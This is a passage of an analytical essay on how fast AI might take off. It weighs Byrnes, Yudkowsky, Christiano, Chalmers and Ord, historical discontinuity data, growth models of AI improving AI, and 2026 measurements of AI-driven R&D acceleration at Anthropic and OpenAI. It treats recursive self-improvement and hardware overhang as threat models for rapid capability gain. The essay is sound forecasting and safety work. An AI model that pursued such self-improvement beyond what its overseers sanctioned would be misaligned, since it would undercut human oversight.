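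The evidence from chimps supports the idea that small changes can have powerful effects. A commenter under *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* thought such changes almost certainly existed, and that the more important question was whether human engineers would fail to find their equivalents in AI. A sudden jump would require engineers to miss one for years while searching for such changes. Byrnes thinks this is happening now, since decades of work have not explained the cortex. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* critically examines Christiano's answer, but ends with only a small shift towards a very fast takeoff.

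Our advantage over chimps also comes partly from culture. People with brains much like ours lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed, and the knowledge needed to build a spaceship took many generations to accumulate. A new kind of AI could read all that knowledge at once, which favours a fast takeoff. But language models have already read most of it, so AI may have gained part of that advantage without the missing principle.

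Yudkowsky also tries to derive an engineering timescale from an evolutionary one. Humans took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI. Because that is a very short time for evolution, he suggests that the corresponding interval for AI could be a month, or even an hour.

The result depends heavily on the period the 10,000 years is compared with. Suppose AI research has lasted seventy years. Our ancestors split from those of chimps roughly six million years ago, and 10,000 years is one six-hundredth of that, equivalent to about six weeks of AI research. Nervous systems are roughly 600 million years old, and compared with that period, 10,000 years is equivalent to about ten hours. If the step that matters is the whole six million years since the split from chimps, the equivalent on this longer scale is about eight months.

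There is no good reason to prefer any of these, because the speed of evolution isn't proportional to the speed of engineering. Natural selection needs a generation to test a change and cannot plan ahead. Engineers can test a change in an afternoon, but somebody has to think of it first. So the comparison with chimps is evidence of how small the step was, but it is very weak evidence of how long people would take to find it.

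### Whether language models lack it

Byrnes says he will not argue in the post for his belief that language models can never reach superintelligence, but he hints at his reasons. Some people can found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year, which existing AI could not do without human help. He also thinks that language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text, which limits them to what humans already know. Deaf children in Nicaragua created a grammatical sign language that nobody had taught them, whereas a language model trained without any grammatical text would not invent grammar.

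The ceiling now looks doubtful. The 3SUM proof that an Anthropic model produced in 2026 was not in any text it could have copied. Developers also train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. The commenter who replied to Byrnes had already argued that almost any paradigm can combine this kind of learning with imitation. Byrnes expected language models to remain research aids, like search engines and programming libraries, but they now do a growing share of the research at the leading laboratories.

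This doesn't show that language models have the principle, because scale may be making up for its absence, as Byrnes says. But it makes a large jump less likely. The stronger AI becomes without the principle, the more capable a new paradigm must be to surpass existing systems. If language models reach superintelligence first, the argument no longer matters, even if somebody later finds a compact principle.

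### Whether worse versions come first

Hanson thinks that innovation consists mostly of small improvements. If so, a single insight would not put a small team far ahead. He objected to Bostrom that a team could take off alone only by becoming better at innovating than the rest of the world combined, which is already trying as hard as it can. Christiano's 2018 essay took up some of Hanson's arguments, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

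Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff depends on the claim that a slightly worse AI will come before superintelligence and will already have transformed the world. He looked for past technologies that had been held up by the lack of a key insight and found no really good examples. People had nearly always discovered the insight long before they needed it, or had started with a weak version and improved it over a long time. He accepted nuclear weapons as the best counterexample.

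In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky replies that a system with 19 of the 20 critical insights need not have 95 percent of the final system's ability. He says that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, added only a little to existing AI techniques yet broke the trend in playing strength. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their famous aeroplane, but the prototypes did not fly at a fifth of its speed. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with 95 percent of its ideas handled a tenth as many transactions.

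He is right about the arithmetic, which depends on how the insights combine:

- If each insight adds an equal amount of ability, 19 of them give 95 percent of the total.
- If each insight doubles ability, 19 of them give 2¹⁹/2²⁰, or half.
- If the system needs every one of them to work at all, 19 give almost nothing.

Only the last case gives the kind of jump the argument depends on. An unfinished brain emulation is a clear example. Most AI methods look more like one of the other two, because engineers can often make up for a missing idea with more data or compute and get a worse system that still works. Yudkowsky's examples show that the last case occurs, but not that intelligence is an instance of it.

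Christiano instead explained AlphaGo by arguing that sudden advances are easier where people have spent little money, as was true of Go before DeepMind put a large team on it. He expected the builders of the first transformative AI to compete in an industry that had already invested trillions of dollars, where cheap gains would be rare. This is a good reason to doubt a sudden jump from language models. It is a weaker objection to Byrnes, because his new paradigm would begin as an obscure and poorly funded field. Such a field could improve very fast once it attracted attention, though it would have to improve a lot to overtake language models.

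Faster hardware, more artificial neurons and large numbers of copies could all take an AI past human level. A gradualist can ask why researchers wouldn't use them earlier, to make up for the weaknesses of an AI still below human level. Byrnes answers this precursor argument by saying that something specific would then have to slow progress down. He can't see what would let the new paradigm do impressive things but keep it short of superintelligence, even after hundreds of person-years of experiments.

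The commenter who replied to him suggested that efficiency would take time to improve. An early brain-like AI might need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime, but somebody with a large data centre could run it while researchers worked to close that gap. The commenter expected such a system to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

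Both sides cite AlphaZero. Byrnes says it takes a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled human and very little to go far beyond. The commenter estimated that AlphaZero gained two to four standard deviations of human Go skill for every tenfold increase in compute. A skilled player is perhaps 2 standard deviations above the median player, and a strongly superhuman program perhaps 7.5. By the commenter's estimate, closing that gap takes 30 to 300 times as much compute. For AI in general, the commenter expected smaller gains around the level of the top humans, about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. At that rate, closing the same gap of 5.5 standard deviations would take nearly 40,000 times as much compute.

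The size of this obstacle depends on how much compute the project needs to reach human level. A group that got there on one gaming card could get 300 times as much compute almost at once, and the largest data centres could supply 40,000 times as much. If reaching human level took a large data centre, nobody could quickly multiply that by 300. So the speed of Byrnes's takeoff depends largely on his compute estimate, which he doesn't defend in the post.

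### How often technology has jumped

Single examples can't show how common jumps are, since each side can find more. The research group AI Impacts tried to count them in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). AI Impacts (2019) collected around ninety suggestions of technological changes that might have been abrupt, many from members of the public. The group chose 21 areas for case studies and examined 38 trends in them, such as the length of bridges and the power of explosives.

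The researchers measured a jump by how many years early the advance arrived. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If it now stands at 800, it has made a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate in only five years, a discontinuity of 95 years. The researchers counted jumps of more than ten years, called those of at least a hundred years large, and judged case by case whether the earlier trend was clear enough to call the jump "robust".

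Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of more than ten years, and 12 had at least one that was both large and robust. Just ten events produced all the large, robust jumps. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, discusses what may have caused each of them:

| Event | What jumped | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | Start of a rapid series of pyramids |
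| SS *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | An engineer's ambition |
| Transatlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866 (two events) | Speed of short messages | Cable replaced ships |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing | Aeroplanes gained enough range |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of span | New design theory and a valuable site |
| Nuclear weapons | Explosive power per weight | New physics, a threshold and heavy spending |
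| Paris Gun | Altitude | An unusual military aim |
| First intercontinental missile | Speed of delivering a weapon | Rockets gained enough range |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | Temperature of superconductivity | A new class of materials |

The list only modestly supports the idea of a missing insight. Nuclear weapons and the superconductor came from surprising science, and the bridge used a new theory. Several other cases involved no deep discovery. For example, aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they could not set a speed record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly that far. When they first did, in 1919, the record speed roughly quadrupled.

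Jumps were also less common in the measures that matter most. The 16 trends for single features of products, such as the size of a ship, had 4.6 jumps each on average, while the other 22 had 0.7. Explosive power per weight jumped by about 7,000 years with nuclear weapons, but they were not clearly a cheaper way to cause an explosion. This fits Christiano's view that progress is smoother in the things people are really trying to improve, although Grace lists that as a question still to check. Neither of the two AI trends, in image recognition and chess, had a jump of more than ten years.

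Another of Grace's observations supports the other side. In 15 trends the rate of progress changed sharply at some point, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. A jump may therefore be a sign that more fast progress will follow.

The share of trends with a large, robust jump (12 of 38, or 32 percent) overstates the base rate, because the researchers looked where they expected to find jumps. AI Impacts calls the figure a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* starts from a separate sample in which 12 of 50 technologies had big discontinuities. It assumes a third of these would pass the stricter test, which gives 4 in 50, or 8 percent, and says even that may be too high.

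These rates are hard to apply to AI because they measure advances in years ahead of the trend. A modest advance in a slow-moving field can be a hundred years ahead, while a huge advance in AI may be only a few years ahead because the field moves so fast. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, an insight that made training a thousand times cheaper would be worth three years of progress. The study would not have counted that as a discontinuity, but it could still be enough for a hard takeoff. Low base rates are therefore a reason to doubt claims about one magical discovery, but they are weak evidence about how fast AI could pass through the human range.

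### Are Bostrom's arguments circular?

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* (Fodor, 2018), an EA Forum post, raises the more basic objection that Bostrom's arguments for a fast takeoff are "fundamentally circular". Fodor says each is plausible only if one already assumes that the takeoff, or some key part of it, is fast. Bostrom's fast takeoff lasts days at most, so Fodor is criticizing a more extreme claim than a hard takeoff over several months.

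The charge that hard-takeoff scenarios rely on unspecified breakthroughs is strongest against Bostrom's argument from two subsystems. He imagines an AI with one part that uses specialised techniques and another that reasons generally. While the general part is weaker, the specialised part gives better answers, so improving the general part makes no visible difference. Once the general part overtakes the specialised one, the whole system improves at the general part's pace. Fodor objects that Bostrom gives no reason to think this pace would be fast enough for a takeoff in days.

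A little mathematics supports Fodor here. If the specialised part has ability s(t) and the general part g(t), the system's performance is the larger of the two, max(s, g). When g overtakes s, the two are equal, so performance doesn't jump. From then on it rises at the same rate as g, so the takeoff is slow if g is rising slowly.

Fodor is right about the speed, but the argument adds an independent reason to expect surprise, since g could have been rising quickly for years without affecting the results that people measure. A commenter under *Superintelligence 6* made much the same point, that the example shows how people could mistake an easy problem for a hard one but doesn't show that the problem is easy.

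A "hardware overhang" exists when far more computing power is available than an AI project is using, so the project could expand very quickly by buying or renting more. The hardware argument isn't circular, because one can determine whether such spare hardware exists without assuming anything about takeoff speed. Fodor instead objects that the situation is implausible, because researchers with a promising system would already be using nearly all the hardware they could get. He adds that some algorithms gain little from extra processors, since their steps have to happen one after another.

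The objection is convincing for the leading language models, because their developers already spend enormous sums on compute. It is weaker for a brain-like AI that a few researchers are testing on a handful of chips, when many data centres built for other purposes already exist. If Byrnes is right about compute, the overhang would be huge, which would be a strong independent reason to expect a fast takeoff. But the same data centres would also let somebody run a cruder version earlier, as the commenter who replied to Byrnes argued, and that would make the takeoff more gradual.

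Fodor also rejects the key-insight argument as implausible. He thinks one insight is far too little to explain something as complex as human intelligence, and that the argument doesn't fit sixty years of slow but steady progress in AI. One reader of the post replied that this progress had looked quite jumpy at times. These are disagreements about evidence, and even if the argument's premise is false, that doesn't make it circular.

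Bostrom's argument does have a problem close to the one Fodor describes, though. In his sentence, Bostrom describes what would happen if researchers were a single insight away from human-level AI. This is nearly true by definition, because supplying the only missing piece completes the system. But it doesn't follow that the completed system would go far beyond human level, and Bostrom offers little reason to think that only one insight is missing. The commenter under *Superintelligence 6* noted that one could say the same about any unfinished project.

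Byrnes tries to supply the missing reason. His evidence from the cortex doesn't assume a fast takeoff, so his version of the argument isn't circular. But that evidence bears mainly on whether a compact principle exists. He bases the claim that superintelligence would follow within 30 person-years on the comparison with AlphaZero and on not being able to think of a bottleneck.

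## The argument that AI doing AI research needs no single breakthrough

Byrnes's argument relies on one large idea. Another argument is that AI systems could make the kinds of improvement that human researchers make now, such as faster training code, cleaner data and better-chosen experiments, and that thousands of these might add up to superintelligence. If each batch of improvements made the AI better at finding the next, the process could be fast enough to be a hard takeoff without any single decisive step.

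### Chalmers's premises

In his 2010 paper, Chalmers builds the argument on three premises. He uses "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human and "AI++" for superintelligence, which he defines demandingly.

1. There will be human-level AI.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++.

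Each line carries the proviso "absent defeaters", so a catastrophe or a decision to stop building would not refute the argument.

Chalmers supports premise 3, the step that contains the intelligence explosion, with a chain in which each system builds a slightly more intelligent successor. His argument requires that the gains not shrink too fast. If each system is 10 percent more intelligent than its maker, then after fifty steps the last one is about 117 times as intelligent as the first maker. If the gain instead halves at every step (10 percent, then 5, then 2.5), the total gain stays below 22 percent however long the chain continues.

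Chalmers assumes that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he says that a fairly small advantage in ability let Alan Turing design a computer, where an average person would have designed nothing of importance. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), objects that this example covers only one point in a long process. Turing worked when the field was new, so his success is little guide to whether the hundredth improvement will come as easily as the first.

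The argument therefore depends on an unknown ratio instead of an unknown discovery. Yudkowsky claimed in 2008 that a soft takeoff would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. This is a claim about that ratio, and a simple growth model can test it.

### A growth model

Let S be the quality of AI software, measured for instance by how many copies of a given AI can run on the same chips. Let R be the research effort at a given moment. Leaving out a constant, the model is

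dS/dt = S^(1−b) × R^a.

The number b measures how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better. The number a measures how much extra effort helps, and is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as good runs twice as many artificial researchers, so R is proportional to S, and

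dS/dt ∝ S^(1+a−b).

The percentage growth rate is then proportional to S^(a−b). It rises over time only if a is greater than b, meaning that the returns to research, r = a/b, exceed 1. Each doubling takes 2^(b−a) times as long as the one before.

Suppose b is 0.5 and the first doubling takes three months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better.

| a | r | Length of tenth doubling | Total for ten doublings |
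|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 months | About 22 months |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 3 months | 30 months |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 5.6 months | About 42 months |

In the top row, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about 45 months. In the bottom row, growth never stops but keeps slowing.

Yudkowsky's claim is weak here. Growth at a constant percentage rate does require r to be exactly 1, but a soft takeoff doesn't require a constant rate. If the transition takes ten doublings, any r from 0.8 to 1.2 gives a duration of roughly two to three and a half years. He is right that the outcomes vary more as r moves further from 1. With the same b and the same time for the first doubling, the transition would take ten months if r were 2 and nearly twelve years if r were 0.2.

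The starting speed matters as much as r. If the first doubling took three weeks instead of three months, ten doublings would take less than ten months even at r = 0.8. That would be a hard takeoff even though progress was steadily slowing. The line often drawn between an explosion and a fizzle, r = 1, is correct in the long run, but institutions would have to live through the first few doublings, which could be fast even if r were below 1.

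### Why the curve need not go vertical

The equation assumes that every improvement feeds back into research immediately. In practice, somebody must first design a change, train a system with it, test the result and put it to work. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), calls the length of this cycle the generation time and shows that it determines whether growth can reach a vertical asymptote, a date before which capability would pass every finite level.

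Let Tₙ be the time the nth round takes and ΔAₙ the gain in capability from it. Ord proves that a vertical asymptote requires two things together:

- the times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total;
- the gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … add up to infinity.

Rounds lasting 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ of a year and so on satisfy the first condition, because their sum never exceeds two years. Rounds lasting 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on do not, because their sum grows without limit. Exceeding one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. If every round takes at least a month, at most twelve fit into a year, and twelve finite gains make a finite total however large each one is.

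Yudkowsky's 1996 series, in which each doubling of speed took half as long as the last, assumes both conditions. Ord finds the same toy model in a 1985 paper by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, and doubts that reality could follow it for long. Training a model takes some minimum time, and developing a successor to today's chip-making machines can take decades. Some loops are very short, as when an AI agent rewrites the software tools around it in seconds, but they change only a small part of what makes the agent good at research and would soon stop producing gains.

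None of this rules out a hard takeoff. If each round of a loop took three months and added the square of the current capability, capability would rise from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. This growth has no vertical asymptote, but it is more than three-million-fold in fifteen months. Ord himself points out that even a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would pack a decade of progress into each year.

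He finds it plausible that progress will go through several phases. It begins at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain. As AI takes over the research, generation times fall and the growth rate rises. Generation times then reach a minimum. If each generation still improves capability by a constant proportion, growth becomes exponential again at a much faster rate, then levels off as AI nears some ceiling. This is a second answer to Yudkowsky, because a minimum generation time could produce steady exponential growth without fine-tuning r, even though such growth looks like an improbable balance in the equation for S.

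Ord's result also limits what anyone can learn from r. A vertical asymptote depends on the loop's entire future course, so an r above 1 over a few doublings is evidence for an asymptote but can't establish it. If monthly growth went from 10 percent to 20 and then 30, and continued in the same way, it would never reach an asymptote, though many people would conclude from those figures that it was heading for one. Ord suggests that governments might require laboratories to report their generation times.

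### Estimates of the returns to research

Nobody has measured r for AI that does its own research. Economists have compared the growth of human research effort in particular branches of software with the improvement that followed. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed this evidence in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), drawing on estimates by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho. For each doubling of research effort, efficiency doubled about 1.4 times in computer vision and about 0.8 times in the chess program Stockfish. Eth and Davidson concluded that accelerating progress was a realistic possibility.

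Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Tom Houlden, adjusts the figure for computer vision upward because better training makes AI more capable as well as cheaper. It then adjusts the figure downward because the stock of chips would be fixed and because ideas should get harder to find near the limits of what software can do. The central estimate of r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. In the illustration above, ten doublings would take seven and a half years if r were 0.4. The adjustments are judgments, and each is bigger than the gap between 1.2 and 1, so the estimate doesn't establish whether AI is above or below the threshold.

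From these inputs, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60 percent chance that software gains alone compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that they compress more than ten. The smaller speedup would be very disruptive but might still leave AI short of superintelligence.

The EA Forum post *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that this method relies on weak data and misspecified models, and finds the evidence for increasing returns suggestive but highly uncertain. One difficulty is that researchers' compute for experiments grew along with their numbers, so the estimates can't cleanly separate the two effects.

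### How far thinking can replace compute

AI systems doing research would need chips to test their ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines whether they could make up for a shortage of chips by thinking harder. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between research labour and compute. The two can largely replace each other if σ is above 1, but each is of limited use without the other if σ is below 1.

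Suppose a laboratory keeps its compute fixed and gets a hundred times as much research labour. In their equation, with equal weights on labour and compute, effective research effort rises about thirtyfold if σ is 2. If σ is 0.5, it less than doubles, and no amount of extra labour could make it double.

Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is above 1, explosive growth requires a to be greater than b, as in the simple model. If σ is below 1, it requires b to be negative, which means ideas must get easier to find as software improves. They consider this fairly implausible, because progress would then have exploded even with a constant number of human researchers.

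To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, giving 27 observations, each of one firm in one year. They looked at how compute per employee changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. Firms bought much more compute, and the simple version of the model gives a σ of 2.58. But the largest models grew too, so an experiment at their scale became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu count these near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, they get a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

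The two estimates are about as far apart as they could be. The data can't settle which is right, because the paper had no figures for each firm's research compute. It assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024, and this assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant. The paper acknowledges that the second estimate could be badly wrong.

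If results from a model a thousandth the size of the leading one carry over reliably, a laboratory can run a thousand small experiments with the compute needed for one at full size. But this helps the loop of AI improving AI accelerate only if AI keeps getting better at predicting large models' results from small ones. In Byrnes's scenario, where superintelligence trains on a handful of chips, compute would hardly be a bottleneck.

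### What the laboratories measured in 2026

Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they relied mainly on an index that Anthropic uses to combine many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

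Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of it. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Most of the measured tasks also have clear answers. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed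 Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) disputes the 80 percent figure. If AI makes researchers more productive, a laboratory has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments, and part of the acceleration is due to that compute. Tadepalli models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling labour alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.46, while doubling both speeds it up by a factor of 2. By this accounting, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

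In a takeoff on a fixed stock of chips, only the labour part of that formula would keep growing. Putting Tadepalli's weights into the corresponding case in Whitfill and Wu, where σ is exactly 1, raises the threshold for accelerating growth to 1/0.55, or about 1.8, for an r measured while labour and compute were growing together. The estimate of 1.4 for computer vision falls short of that. However, laboratories are still buying chips rapidly, so a real takeoff need not happen on a fixed stock.

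OpenAI's researchers have quickly handed work to AI. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reports OpenAI figures showing that the heaviest tenth of AI users among them went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. This spending measures input, and an expensive agent can still waste time. Patel also quotes Anthropic's figure that its model Claude was leading more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work by August, up from under 1 percent in February.

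So the loop exists and is getting stronger, but none of these numbers is an estimate of r. A laboratory that moves from a little AI help to a lot will speed up once, whatever the value of r. To test whether growth feeds on itself, researchers would have to remove the effect of extra chips and see whether the next improvement in AI brought a further speed-up of similar size.

### What researchers expect

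Many AI researchers already think no breakthrough is needed. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding, then handles parts of research projects and eventually runs whole ones.

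Interviewees at the leading companies mostly thought that incremental improvements would be enough to automate AI research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take conceptual breakthroughs. One professor described automated research as a huge search through design choices and saw nothing to prevent it from replacing a PhD student. A PhD student argued, in effect, that the valuable ideas are the ones nobody can recognise in advance. Fifteen of the 25 interviewees distinguished between carrying out research and deciding what to research, and often expected the second to be harder. Compute came up as a possible limit in eleven interviews, and data in five.

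The split between companies and universities is hard to interpret. Company researchers have the advantage of seeing unreleased systems, and one of them recalled a series of past objections that had "just turned out to be false". But people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join such companies, whose investors reward confidence. Academics told Field and colleagues that open interest in an intelligence explosion could make them look like cranks, so their scepticism may be partly professional caution. The sample is also small, with only 25 participants. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found some of the participants by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement. Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could achieve it, which is probably weak evidence about the field as a whole.

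### Thorstad's and Naam's objections

Thorstad's paper gives five reasons for doubt, including that a claim this extraordinary needs strong evidence and that chips, energy and money impose limits. He also argues that ideas get harder to find. In drug research, for example, a billion dollars now yields far fewer new medicines than it did in the 1950s. Another of his reasons is that any stage of research that can't speed up will hold back the rest. If half of a research cycle is spent waiting for experiments, even infinitely fast thinking can only double its speed.

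His fifth reason is that huge increases in computing power have produced only steady, linear gains in fields such as chess and weather forecasting. Ord has a good reply, although he doesn't mention Thorstad. Chess programs improve linearly on the Elo scale, but that scale is logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so one could equally say the programs improve exponentially. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence. This weakens Thorstad's objection, but it equally weakens any argument that infers an intelligence explosion from a steep graph.

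Thorstad's other objections are strongest against acceleration that lasts through many orders of magnitude, which is what he set out to criticise. They are weaker against a burst of ten doublings, because a takeoff could last under a year even if ideas were getting harder to find throughout.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself, but says the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. If his measure of strength corresponds to r, then r is between 0.1 and 0.2, well below Davidson and Houlden's range, and ten doublings in the illustration would take between twelve and fifteen years. Naam argues that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be necessary just to prevent a slowdown. He still expects very rapid progress compared with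 other technologies, and says he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

Naam also argued in September that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's report, published six weeks later, makes this harder to maintain, at least for one company. It doesn't refute his claim about the loop, because a weak loop combined with more chips and a sudden shift of work to AI could also double the pace for a year. The disagreement should narrow quite soon, because if Naam is right, the acceleration will fade once AI is doing most of the work it can do.

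### Patel's case

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, spent much of the year and a half before November 2026 arguing that models' poor ability to learn on the job limited their usefulness. That month he said he had changed his mind. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to match or surpass the best experts in every field by 2030.

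His main evidence comes from mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. He grants Ord's point, made elsewhere, that these systems prove things but show little sign of asking deep questions or opening up new fields. He replies that they solved the problem without those talents. Mathematicians care about new concepts for their own sake, but AI laboratories mostly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or models smarter, and a machine can try one change after another.

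Patel adds that past advances in AI often combined ideas that were already known. He cites a friend, the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier than they did. This is suggestive, but it is easier to see in hindsight which ideas belonged together. A researcher in 2015 would have faced thousands of other combinations, and trying them all would have taken a lot of compute.

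*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* replies to a reader who works with AI every day and said that it performs far worse than Patel suggests. Patel agreed that current systems are worse than people at almost everything, but he thinks that narrow progress in AI research would spread because learning methods are general. The transformer, for example, began as a translation tool and turned out to be good at nearly everything else. He imagines a single year with as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, or roughly six years' worth. This falls between the two cases to which Davidson and Houlden gave probabilities of 60 and 20 percent, so his forecast is somewhat bolder than theirs.

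The other objection, from Cindy Wu, is that improving a model's score on a metric is easier than designing the metric, and that most of the work of making AI more general lies in turning vague goals into measures a system can't cheat. Patel replied with several measures that seem hard to game: how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, and how many open mathematical problems it solves. He also proposed testing whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could arrive at general relativity, which is close to the test Genewein and colleagues expect a model to fail.

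He is right that such measures exist, and they would help a laboratory recognise a more general system, but they would help less in building one. Predicting unseen text gives a useful signal after every small change, whereas almost every idea would score zero on a test of inventing general relativity, so an AI couldn't use that test to improve step by step. On data, Patel cites a study he commissioned with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, which found that better data explained more of the progress in initial training since 2019 than better model designs did. Most of the gain came from filtering and artificially generated text. An AI could plausibly take over this ordinary work, and the finding supports the claim that unglamorous improvements add up.

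Informed people still disagree about how likely this is, though less than one might expect. In the conversation *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that leads to AI beyond any human expert before 2029 at about 20 percent, while Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of *AI 2027*, put it at more than 50 percent.

### Where the missing discovery went

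In one sense this argument does remove the need for an unspecified breakthrough. A long and regular record of progress can justify expecting the next thousand improvements even if nobody can name them. Chip designers in 1975 couldn't have described the inventions behind the next ten doublings in the number of transistors, but those who trusted the trend did well.

However, this record comes from human researchers whose supply of compute kept growing. Projecting it through a takeoff means assuming that it continues when AI chooses the experiments and labour grows much faster than the supply of chips. If AI turns out to be excellent at running experiments but poor at choosing them, the loop would move only as fast as people could choose them, until somebody found a way to give AI better research judgment. Finding that way is an unspecified breakthrough of grade 2, because we can say what it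 must do but not how. A reliable way to train AI on work that has no checkable answers is another.

Ord notes that these economic models mostly describe an explosion in efficiency, or in the amount of artificial labour, and that a model of an actual intelligence explosion is still missing. A thousandfold gain in efficiency means a thousand times as many artificial researchers on the same chips. They might be enough to find whatever new paradigm superintelligence requires, but saying that they will find it specifies the step only to the extent that there is evidence they can make such discoveries. AI's successes so far are mostly on problems that people had already posed.

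The argument therefore depends on the assumption that returns stay high, rather than on a particular discovery. This is progress, because a laboratory could learn something about r, which measures those returns, without waiting for a takeoff. Under Tadepalli's formula, a project given ten times as much AI labour and no extra compute should advance about three and a half times as fast. If it advanced only 20% faster, Naam's view would look much more plausible. An eightfold speedup, repeated with the next generation of models, would make it hard to keep expecting a slow transition.

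## Whether a discovery can be forecast before anyone has made it

Both arguments for a hard takeoff depend on discoveries that nobody has made yet. Byrnes's argument requires someone to find the core of intelligence. The argument from AI doing AI research requires thousands of smaller discoveries, and probably also a way to give AI better research judgment. Some philosophers have argued that nobody can predict a discovery, because anyone who could predict it would already have made it. If that were true without qualification, nobody could forecast that a takeoff will happen or that it won't.

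### What Popper and MacIntyre rule out

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper attacked "historicism", the belief that history follows laws and that people can use these laws to foretell its course. Marx's prediction that capitalism must give way to socialism was one of his main targets. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out Popper's reasoning in five steps, of which these three do most of the work:

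1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper's reason for step 2 was that if knowledge grows at all, "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". He found this convincing but admitted it was not a logical proof, and he also offered a more formal argument. According to *Can we predict the future course of history?*, an essay on the preface, he held that no predictor, whether a human scientist or a "calculating machine", can predict its own future results by scientific methods. For example, if a program worked out this afternoon exactly how it would prove a theorem tomorrow, it would have proved the theorem this afternoon.

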